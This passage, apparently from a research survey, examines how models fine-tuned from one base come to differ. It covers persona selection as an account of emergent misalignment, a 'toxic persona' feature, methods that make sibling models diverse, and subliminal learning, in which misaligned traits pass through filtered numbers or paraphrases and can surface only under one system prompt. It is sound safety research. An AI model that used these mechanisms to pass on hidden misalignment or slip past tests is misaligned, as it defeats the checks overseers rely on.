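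The fine-tuned versions of Llama differ mainly in manner. When asked where to buy steroids, the original model refused curtly. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, but both also refused. The loving and ethically minded versions scored about as well as the original on a general exam (65% and 64%, against 67%). The malicious version scored much lower, at 54%, probably because its constitution encouraged misleading answers. These results give no evidence that changing a model's character makes it useful as a second opinion.

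The choice of starting model mattered little. The researchers repeatedly offered each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had GLM 4.5 Air infer the choice from its answer. This produced a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training on the same constitution therefore made models from different bases more alike, while models from the same base moved apart when their constitutions differed. One weakness of this test is that the judge had also been the teacher, so it may have favoured traits expressed in its own style.

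### Choosing among characters the base already knows

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for why training a model on bad code can make it recommend crimes, and they say many others had suggested the same explanation before. To predict novels, speeches and forum arguments, a base model has to learn how different kinds of people write and behave. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. According to this view, every training example is also evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more malicious in general.

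In its strictest form, this treats fine-tuning as a case of updating on evidence:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose an honest assistant starts out 1,000 times as likely as a saboteur, but the saboteur is twice as likely to give each insecure answer. Ten independent examples multiply the saboteur's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. If the honest assistant had started out a billion times as likely, it would take 30 examples. Real training is far less efficient, and Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong. But the calculation shows why a small dataset could have a large effect. It also shows why the security-course framing could remove that effect, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code if a teacher asked for it.

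The formula also suggests that if the base model already represents both a sarcastic critic and a gentle counsellor well, a few thousand examples should be enough to make one sibling of each, however different they are. But if the base model gives a character a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can select it. Training would have to build that character, which should take much more data. For traits that seldom appear in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off, Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AIs that have them to the training text. The metaphor experiments fit this on a small scale, since a familiar image needed one example and a bizarre one needed several copies of its example.

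Changing the base model may add few new characters, because developers pretrain on much the same books and websites. Maiya and colleagues' three models converged, which fits this prediction, but a simpler explanation is that all three learned from the same teacher model's answers.

Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues discuss fits less well with the idea that fine-tuning selects a character the base model already has. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability question, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model, tested on many versions of the message, typically gave both about the same probability. The model was writing the user's words, not the assistant's, so fine-tuning had changed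 more than the assistant's character. They also cite a study in which small models seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Chess skill isn't a character, but the study suggests that fine-tuning isn't always selection.

### Do misaligned siblings change in the same way?

If separate fine-tunes select the same bad character, they should change the model's activations in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025. For each misaligned model they computed

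v = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

and compared the directions of these vectors. As Li and colleagues report, the cosine similarity between vectors from models trained on different datasets was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Removing the direction found in one model also made the others less misaligned.

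Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components in their three Qwen siblings. Out of 368 attention heads, they picked the five in each model that pushed its activations most in the misaligned direction. Three heads were on all three lists. Replacing the output of a model's five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the finance model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between siblings. But these tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consisted of bad advice.

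Similar changes in sibling models are weak evidence for persona selection, because similar training data should change them in similar ways whether or not the base model contains anything like a character. Finding the character in the base model before fine-tuning would be stronger evidence.

The OpenAI study comes close to this. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. Among 2.1 million features, they found one, the "toxic persona", that was more active in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. In ordinary text, this feature responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

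Nadaf went further by blocking such a structure during training. He had an instruction-tuned Qwen model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. From these differences he identified a few directions before any misaligned training. When he fine-tuned the model with these directions removed from its activations, it gave no misaligned answers, compared with 27.7% when nothing was removed. Removing random directions didn't change the rate. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have stayed aligned because it learned so little. We also don't know whether the directions come from pretraining or from Qwen's own instruction tuning.

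*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced features like these to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. Persona selection can explain this, since an answer in the assistant's voice is much stronger evidence about the assistant's character than a story about a villain is.

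Li and colleagues raise the strongest objection to a single shared direction. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. In a Qwen model, the medical direction had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction for odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but only −0.12 when the same tastes were written as code. The shared direction may therefore reflect conversational training data as much as malice.

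Persona selection can still explain this if the base model knows several bad characters and different datasets select different ones. The OpenAI researchers did find several sarcastic features besides the toxic one, in proportions that varied with the dataset. But one can explain any result by inventing another character. A fairer test would be to pretrain a model on text with hardly any villains or saboteurs, then fine-tune it on insecure code. If it became malicious just as quickly, that would be strong evidence against persona selection. It would also count against persona selection if a small dataset reliably produced a broad and consistent character unlike anyone in the pretraining text, or if blocking the supposed character left the model able to do the narrow task but didn't prevent the misalignment.

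### Broad, new and lasting changes

These experiments mostly show that fine-tuning can make broad changes. A broad change may not be new to the base model, and even a new one may not last.

The new character seems to fade with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts and used the original model's activations to measure how far each one was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates the relationship, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result. But the pattern held across many layers.

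They argue that this rules out a general evil persona, because models that were only told to be evil didn't show the same pattern. But their results for those models vary too much to settle the question. The correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. A fine-tuned model might also select a bad character for some prompts and the usual assistant for others.

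Whether a change is new is harder to measure. Nadaf's original Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in his test, so the behaviour was new in practice, but the directions behind it already existed in the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict a model's alignment scores on individual prompts from its activations before the narrow fine-tuning, which also suggests that much of the result is determined before fine-tuning. *Open Character Training* is similarly limited as evidence that fine-tuning creates new traits, since sarcasm and poetry are common on the web. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters, in which case models from the same base may differ partly because one has lost abilities the base had.

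Most of the evidence suggests that further training can easily undo such differences between sibling models. The OpenAI researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a wider test, some undesirable behaviours hadn't fully disappeared after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad change in character was easier to reverse than the insecure coding that had caused it.

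Maiya and colleagues tried to break the characters with prompts, not further training, so their tests don't show how much a small dataset could change them. A sarcastic Llama that ignores requests to stop being sarcastic could still lose its sarcasm after training on a few hundred ordinary examples.

A change can also persist where ordinary tests don't detect it. The OpenAI researchers found that the toxic feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen model had seemed aligned, but it behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts. Their early-stopped DeepSeek model, however, did no worse than the version trained on secure code.

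## Which methods aim to produce different models from one base?

In most of the experiments so far, models fine-tuned from the same base differed as a by-product of training for something else. Someone who wants different models, for an ensemble or a second opinion, can vary a few random numbers, the training data, or the training goal between fine-tunes, or change the weights directly.

### Leaving it to chance

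The simplest method is to repeat the same fine-tuning several times. Each run can shuffle the training examples differently or use a different random subset of them. If the task needs a new output layer, such as one that sorts pictures into ten categories, each run can also start that layer with different random weights.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared these three sources of chance. It aimed to estimate a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, without knowing the right answers, from how often siblings agree. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of ordinary photographs and 75% of blurred ones. If their mistakes are fairly independent, they will agree much less often on the blurred photographs. But if they make the same mistakes, they will agree almost as often as before, so their agreement won't reveal the drop in accuracy.

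The method fits a straight line to the agreement of many pairs of siblings on familiar and unfamiliar data, then uses its slope a and intercept b to predict accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on unfamiliar data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into an unbounded number, which makes the points fit a line better. The table shows the average prediction error as a percentage of the true score. A low error suggests that the siblings disagreed about as much as the method requires. The rows use slightly different versions of the method, so errors are comparable only within a row.

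| Base and training | Unfamiliar data | Random new weights | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, probing | Corrupted photographs | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | Corrupted photographs | 29.4 | 70.0 | 33.6 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, picks the answer out of a passage | Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, picks the answer out of a passage | Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
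| GPT-2, LoRA, writes the answer | Amazon reviews | 13.9 | 12.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-2, LoRA, writes the answer | Reddit posts | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10.1 |

With probing on CLIP, only randomly initializing the output layer produced enough variety. This is probably because probes trained on the same frozen features end up with nearly the same weights, whatever the order of the data. The random initial weights persist mainly in directions that the training data hardly constrain, and those directions can matter on unfamiliar inputs.

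The source of randomness mattered less in the study's 450 full fine-tuning runs of two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, although a random output layer still worked best. In another experiment, GPT-2 generated its answers as text, so it needed no new output layer, and the randomly initialized weights were the ones LoRA adds. All three sources of randomness produced enough variety in this experiment. Its setup was the closest to how developers fine-tune language models now.

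The paper attributes this to the model having more ways to diverge when it can choose any token. But these runs also used a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning did, so they may have diverged because they moved further from the base. Image classifiers trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data also varied enough with any of the three sources, which fits the second explanation.

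These differences in answers are only an indirect measure of how often one sibling would catch another's errors. The researchers let accuracy vary because they needed models with a range of accuracies to fit the line. Each sibling requires one fine-tuning run. Training on a subset takes less compute, but each model then learns from less data, as little as 10% of the full set in the main experiments.

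### What repeated runs can't fix

Cohen and colleagues study what repeated training can achieve in theory. If a training run has probability q of producing a model that wrongly rejects a particular person, then k models trained on separate samples of data will all reject that person with probability qᵏ, as in the earlier example of three banks with independent errors.

Separate samples are expensive, so the alternative is to train k times on one sample with different random seeds. Provided q is below one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that

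chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

where ρ measures how often a run with a fixed seed would change its prediction about the person if it had a different training sample. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three runs all fail at most 0.8% of the time. But this guarantee covers only a proportion 1 − √ρ of possible samples, which is 90% here. With one of the other samples, all three models might fail however often one repeats the training.

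A low ρ also requires a lot of data, since the amount needed grows roughly as 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data between the models, unless the developer needs this kind of stability for another reason. Each model learns from fewer examples, but the models' errors are more independent. In a simplified setting where some rule fits the data perfectly, they use an earlier result to show that two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than the standard guarantee allows for one model trained on all the data.

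Neither method supplies missing information. In the earlier example, where a sample of 1,000 people missed a rare group, retraining on the same sample doesn't help, but a sample of 5,000 would miss the group only 0.7% of the time.

A shared base can cause the same problem. Let q_B be the chance that a model fine-tuned from base B fails on this person, and suppose the fine-tuning runs are independent once the base is fixed. The chance that k models all fail is then

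- with one shared base: the average of (q_B)ᵏ over possible bases
- with k separate bases: (the average of q_B)ᵏ

Models built on one shared base are at least as likely to all reject the same applicant as models built on independently drawn bases. For example, suppose one base in ten has a blind spot that makes every model built on it reject a certain applicant, and the other nine cause no such errors. The probability that three models all reject the applicant is 10% if they share a base and 0.1% if each has its own independently drawn base. Rerunning only the fine-tuning generally can't repair such a blind spot. The calculation doesn't show how common blind spots are, and real bases may share them because they are trained on much of the same text.

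### Training models to disagree

A more direct method is to reward models for giving different answers. Two models, A and B, learn from the same labelled examples, and their loss has an extra term for unlabelled ones:

loss = loss of A on labelled data + loss of B on labelled data + λ × average of −ln(chance that A and B disagree on unlabelled data)

The number λ sets how much disagreement matters. If there are two possible answers and models A and B give the first one probabilities p_A and p_B, the chance that they disagree is p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A). If both models give it 90%, the chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If model B instead gives it 10%, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

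This can find a useful second rule when the labelled data fit more than one. In a version of the shortcut experiment by Lubana and colleagues where every labelled photograph has a box whose position matches the object, a model could rely on either the box or the object. If some unlabelled photographs have boxes in the wrong place, the two rules give different answers on them, and the extra term pushes B toward the rule A doesn't use. Finding out which model learned the right rule then takes a few more labelled photographs.

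But if A already uses the only sensible rule, B can disagree only by giving wrong answers. Suppose there are two possible answers and A is right on 90% of the unlabelled photographs. If B always disagrees with A, it is right on 10%. The two models never fail together, so their joint-failure ratio is zero, but B is useless as a second opinion because its answer can always be worked out from A's.

The choice of unlabelled data therefore matters as much as the loss. The data should include cases where plausible rules conflict, but few where the right answer is obvious. Language models that generate free text can also score well on many measures of disagreement by changing their wording while keeping the same mistaken conclusion.

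Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that diversity for its own sake may only add wrong or arbitrary predictions. They suggest developing training objectives that penalise errors the models share. This requires labels, and models often get nearly all their labelled training examples right, which leaves few shared errors to learn from. A developer would probably have to set aside some labelled data for this penalty.

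Disagreement training can lead the models to make different mistakes, which makes one more useful as a second opinion on another. It takes little more work than ordinary fine-tuning if suitable unlabelled data exist, though each model also has to process those data. The loss doesn't keep the models equally accurate, so the developer has to check their accuracy separately.

### Copies that learn from their own debates

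Models can also come to differ because they have different jobs and learn from different data. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, made three "generators" and three "critics" from copies of one language model and trained them on 500 problems without an answer key. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each generator answers every problem.
2. Each critic reads a summary of the other answers and writes a revised one.
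3. A majority vote over the revised answers decides what counts as correct.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that match the vote. Each critic trains on its own debates that ended with the winning answer, in a chosen mix of cases where the first answer was wrong and cases where it was already right.

The updated models then repeat the procedure. Each model trains on a different set of answers, so a generator that tends to use algebra, for example, can come to use it more often while another keeps drawing diagrams.

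On the easier problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 22.5% to 28.2% over the same rounds. In the comparison, one model was trained on the pooled answers, and every participant in the debate was a copy of it. Its accuracy peaked after one round and then fell.

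The researchers measured diversity in two ways. The first was how low a probability one critic assigned to the other critics' answers. By this measure, the separate models' answers grew more diverse over the rounds and were more diverse than the single model's. The second was how far apart the answers were in meaning, which stayed about the same for the separate models and dropped sharply for the single model. Accuracy and diversity also tended to rise together, but there were too few rounds to tell which caused the other.

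However, separate training data may not have caused the difference. The table shows accuracy on MATH after one round, with a standard error of about two percentage points in most cases.

| Starting model | Debate without fine-tuning | One model fine-tuned | Separate generators only | Separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7% | 56.8% | 50.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 53.4% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 58.8% |
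| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 19.2% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 57.4% |

Separate generators without trained critics did no better than a single model in any of the four cases. The gain appeared only when the critics were trained too, so teaching some copies to revise answers may matter more than making the copies different. Separate data could still matter in later rounds, when the single model's answers had narrowed.

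All these figures are for the group's final vote. Subramaniam and colleagues don't report whether the individual models made different mistakes, and they didn't control for accuracy when they compared diversity. The vote also serves as the answer key for training, so if most of the models make the same mistake because of their shared base, training teaches them to repeat it. Mistral still improved from a starting accuracy of only 17%, perhaps because its wrong answers were too scattered to win many votes.

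The method needs a lot of compute because it involves training and running six models instead of one. The experiments on open models used four high-end GPUs and took 12 to 24 hours to generate answers.

### Different rewards for different people

If the aim is to serve people who want different things, a developer can give each sibling a separate reward function, or preference data from a different community. The formula for the ideal tuned model under a KL penalty shows what to expect. For two siblings with rewards r₁ and r₂ and the same penalty, dividing one formula by the other gives

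p₁(y) / p₂(y) = constant × exp(β × (r₁(y) − r₂(y)))

The base model's probabilities cancel out, so the gap between the siblings depends only on how their rewards differ. Suppose r₁ scores a blunt answer 0.5 higher than a tactful one, r₂ scores it 0.5 lower, and β is 5. The first sibling's odds of giving the blunt answer over the tactful one are then e⁵, or about 148, times the second's.

But if both rewards score right and wrong answers to a maths problem the same way, both sibling models have the same odds of giving a right answer rather than a wrong one. In this idealised case, the models make the same mistakes even though separate rewards gave them different values. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so it may also change their mistakes, but the rewards don't make those changes useful.

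The formula also suggests a way to serve people whose preferences lie between those of two groups. If w is the weight on the first group's reward, the ideal model for the weighted average of the two rewards is

p(y) = constant × p₁(y)ʷ × p₂(y)¹⁻ʷ

So a developer could combine the siblings' predictions without training a third model. The combination is exact only for the probabilities of whole answers. In practice, a language model would have to apply it token by token, which is an approximation.

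Liu and colleagues' opinion-survey experiments and Maiya and colleagues' character training are strong evidence that training models on separate data can give them different values, though neither study kept the models' general accuracy equal.

A developer who trains a separate reward model for each community should also consider which base model those reward models are built on. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base, so two built on the same base could share a bias that neither community holds and pass it on to both fine-tuned models. The main cost is collecting enough preferences from each group, since models fine-tuned with LoRA take little storage.

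### Guessing new weights at random

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made siblings without any gradient training. They copied a pretrained model many times and added random noise to each copy's weights:

copy = original weights + σ × noise

Here σ is a small number that sets the amount of noise. They tested each copy on 200 training questions, kept the best copies, and combined their answers to new questions by vote. In the main experiments, they made 5,000 copies and kept 50.

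Small random changes do little harm to a large language model, and some help, whereas heavy noise ruined the face adapters of Grävinghoff and colleagues. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, none of the randomly changed copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters did as well as the original, but 64% did as well or better when the model had 32 billion parameters.

The vote raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. Across several models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. It can also be very fast because all the copies can be tested at once. A run with 2,000 copies of Olmo 3 7B Instruct took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors and reached 70% on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to hit a target.

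However, the main comparison used a vote across 50 random copies but gave each model trained with reinforcement learning only one attempt. With a vote over 50 attempts on Countdown, those models also reached about 79%. Much of the gain on GSM8K came from formatting answers correctly. In a separate analysis that marked answer format strictly, fixing the format added 19.0 percentage points, and solving problems the original model had got wrong added 12.3.

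Gan and Isola argue that the copies are specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others. They ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated

D = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on different tasks

D is 0 if the same copies do best on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. D rose with model size, which they take as a sign of greater specialisation.

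But D would also be close to 1 if the rankings were pure luck. The scores of larger models varied less when noise was added, so chance may have had more influence on their rankings. A better test would be to check whether the copies that did best on chemistry also do best on new chemistry questions and still do worse on maths.

Luck probably also affects the selection. With 5,000 copies scored on only 200 questions, the best score is likely to overstate how good that copy is. This may be one reason the single best copy did much worse than the vote of 50, although it still beat the original.

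A small experiment suggests that the variety produced by adding noise to a model's weights depends on the base model. Gan and Isola pretrained a simple network to continue curves, then added noise to its weights. If the network had learned from many kinds of curve, its noisy copies continued a straight line in many different ways, and some fitted well. If it had seen only straight lines, the copies hardly differed. Without pretraining, random changes had almost no useful effect. Gan and Isola don't know whether the same explanation holds for large language models.

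The copies take almost no storage, because the original weights and the random seed are enough to recreate each one. Using them takes a lot of compute, since every question needs 50 answers. Gan and Isola reduced this compute by training one model on the answers of the best 50. That model scored 84.3% on GSM8K in the example above, compared with 87.1% for the vote. As with the averaged StarSSE networks, a single model could provide much of the benefit.

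The method changes the format and content of answers, and sometimes which problems the model solves. Selection favours accurate copies but doesn't make them equally accurate. The study didn't measure how often the copies made the same mistakes. The gains levelled off with larger models and more copies, so it is unclear how far random changes can take a model beyond what its base can do.

### Widening one model's answers

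Related work changes the SFT loss so that a model keeps more of its variety. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the usual drop in variety to the model ignoring rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. The paper's loss, TOFU, combines an existing remedy for each problem.

To limit forgetting, TOFU trains a sharpened version of the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens 70% and 30%. Squaring these numbers and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 84% and 16%. If the loss uses the sharpened figures, the first token's probability is already fairly high, so training pushes the second token's probability towards zero less strongly.

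The other part gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. For a correct token with probability p, it multiplies the size of the update by

(1 − p)ᵞ − γp(1 − p)ᵞ⁻¹ ln p

where γ controls how strongly the weight depends on p. With γ at 2, a token at 90% gets about 3% of the normal weight, while one at 10% gets about 122%. Rare patterns therefore have more influence on training. Klypa and Cherednichenko report that, across several models and tests, TOFU made answers more varied while keeping their quality high.

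TOFU aims for diversity within a single model. Two models trained with it on the same data would probably have much the same range of answers. Its training loss could still be useful to someone who wants many different attempts at a problem and can check them reliably. They may not need several models, and a single model with more varied answers is easier to train and store than several would be.

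## Do models from the same base pass traits to each other?

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If models from the same base are trained on one another's outputs, the differences that fine-tuning gave them may fade, even if the outputs don't seem to reflect those differences. For example, the model that Minder and colleagues examined came to like cats after training on lists of numbers.

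### Owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. A model, the teacher, gets an instruction saying that it loves owls, then continues many lists of numbers.
2. The researchers throw out any answer that refers to the trait or isn't in the right format.
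3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, and these teachers' students became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

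Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. They instructed a teacher, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those with nearly perfect scores and no words related to the animal. Compared with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction, students trained on these paraphrases had a preference 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. For elephants, wolves and owls, the difference was less than 4 points.

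The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of lines like "Dolphins are vicious bullies" chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. But the significance tests compare answers to different questions and don't account for variation between training runs, so I trust the large differences more than the 2-point ones.

### Why a shared start matters

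A little algebra shows why a student could move towards its teacher by imitating unrelated outputs. Suppose fine-tuning moved the teacher's weights from W₀ to W₀ + Δ, and the student is still at W₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the number prompts differ from the student's by about JΔ. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output responds to a nudge in each weight. Training the student to reduce the squared difference between the outputs moves its weights, in the first small step, in the direction

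JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this direction with Δ shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = (JΔ) · (JΔ) = |JΔ|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. For example, in a model with two weights, fine-tuning might raise both by 0.1 in the teacher. If the output on a number prompt rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, the teacher's output is 0.3 higher than the student's. The student's step is then proportional to (0.3, 0.6), which raises both weights.

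This doesn't guarantee that the student gains the trait. If the liking for owls increases with the sum of the two weights, it rises in both models. But if it increases with three times the first weight minus twice the second, it rises in the teacher and falls in the student. The student's step is guaranteed not to reduce the trait only if Δ points in the direction that increases the trait fastest, as it would if the teacher had acquired the trait in one small training step.

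The argument also doesn't show how large the effect is, since JΔ could be tiny, or whether it persists through long training. After many steps, the student may have found another way to match the numbers, such as memorising which digits are common.

The same argument applies to the difference between two siblings at W₀ + Δ₁ and W₀ + Δ₂, provided both are still close to the base. If one imitates the other, its first step reduces the distance between them or leaves it unchanged. The argument fails for a student from another base. Its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons and its Jacobian is different, so the inner product can be negative.

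### From a prompt to a change in the weights

The owl experiment doesn't quite fit this argument, because its teacher is the original model with an extra instruction, so Δ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They averaged a model's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, and called the difference a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model's activations had much the same effect as the instruction. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifted its activations in a direction similar to the vector's.

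Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both models. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students gained almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of its preference disappeared. Across 16 animals, the traits that passed to students tended to be those the vector could produce directly. They acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

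This also suggests why a different base should block the transfer. The vector for loving cats changes which numbers a model writes, but how it changes them depends on the details of that model. To test this, they measured whether adding a model's own trait vector helped it predict the text of a model with the same trait. It helped most reliably when the same model had written the text. Adding the vectors made an Olmo model worse at predicting a Qwen model's numbers. The vectors helped in every combination of Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think. This is the closest test to real siblings, but it measured only prediction, and they didn't train either model on the other's text.

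Ordinary language can evidently carry a trait between models with different bases, even if lists of numbers usually can't. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, had a small Olmo 2 model score 740,000 existing preference pairs by how much an instruction to be sycophantic increased its preference for the better answer. They kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs and used DPO to train the same model and four others on them, including a Llama and a Qwen. All five became more sycophantic than they did when trained on random pairs. The team that devised this selection method had found that the pairs it selects look unrelated to the instruction.

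### Is it only an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 lists of numbers per animal, using many LoRA ranks. The effect generally rose with rank and then fell. For cats, the student's preference peaked at 39.0% at rank 8, up from a baseline of 9.5%, and was 1.4% at rank 128. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

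Trait transfer also depended on the system prompt, the text that gives a chat model its identity before the conversation starts. The table below shows how often students named a wolf after training with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The original model named a wolf 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
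|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

With the matching prompt, the answer depends heavily on the rank, but with the other two prompts it hardly changes. The students therefore seem to have learned to like wolves mainly when told that they are Qwen. When the researchers applied the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, they recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, but applying the changes everywhere else recovered very little. A test could therefore detect the trait in such a student under one system prompt and miss it under another.

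The evidence that full fine-tuning doesn't pass traits between models is fairly good but not conclusive. Nief and colleagues found no effect, but they list only one learning rate, and full fine-tuning usually works best at a lower rate than LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models. The two groups disagree about whether the effect depends on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that it requires an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, such as Adam, and doesn't occur with plain gradient descent. Nief and colleagues got similar results with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings.

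Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and Gisler and colleagues used the same service for their paraphrase experiments. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes, so it may have used LoRA too. These results therefore can't settle whether the effect depends on LoRA, but the paraphrase experiments do show that it isn't limited to numbers.

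Cloud and colleagues' small networks are better evidence against the claim. According to Blank and colleagues, the effect in those networks didn't depend on low-rank training or a particular optimiser, and one step of plain gradient descent was enough to produce it. The first-order argument should also work best in this setting.

In the strongest counterexample from language models, Nathan Hu and colleagues trained only a model's embedding matrix, the table that converts each token into the numbers that enter the first layer. This method doesn't use LoRA, but it produced a stronger effect than the usual LoRA recipe and worked even in Llama models, which had shown almost no effect before. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during both training and testing also strengthened the effect. Both changes may make it easier for the student to learn something that acts like the teacher's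 instruction.

They also showed that the trait can be in the data when the student doesn't pick it up. Suppose we look for the system prompt s that makes the teacher's answers most predictable to the original model. The average loss is

loss(s) = constant + average KL(answers with the teacher's prompt, answers with s)

The KL divergence is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can do better on average. Searching every possible prompt is impossible, but in 18 of 20 runs on a Qwen model's numbers, their approximate method recovered a prompt that named the right animal. It also worked on numbers from Llama models whose students had shown almost no change.

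Calling the effect a "LoRA artefact" is therefore too strong. LoRA makes the effect easier to produce in the open models researchers have tested, and full fine-tuning seems to suppress it, but whether a student picks up the trait depends more generally on which weights training can change. Filtering the shared text for obvious signs of a trait isn't enough to keep sibling models different. Testing the model that wrote the text is probably more useful, as Gisler and colleagues suggest.

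### Groups that train on their joint output

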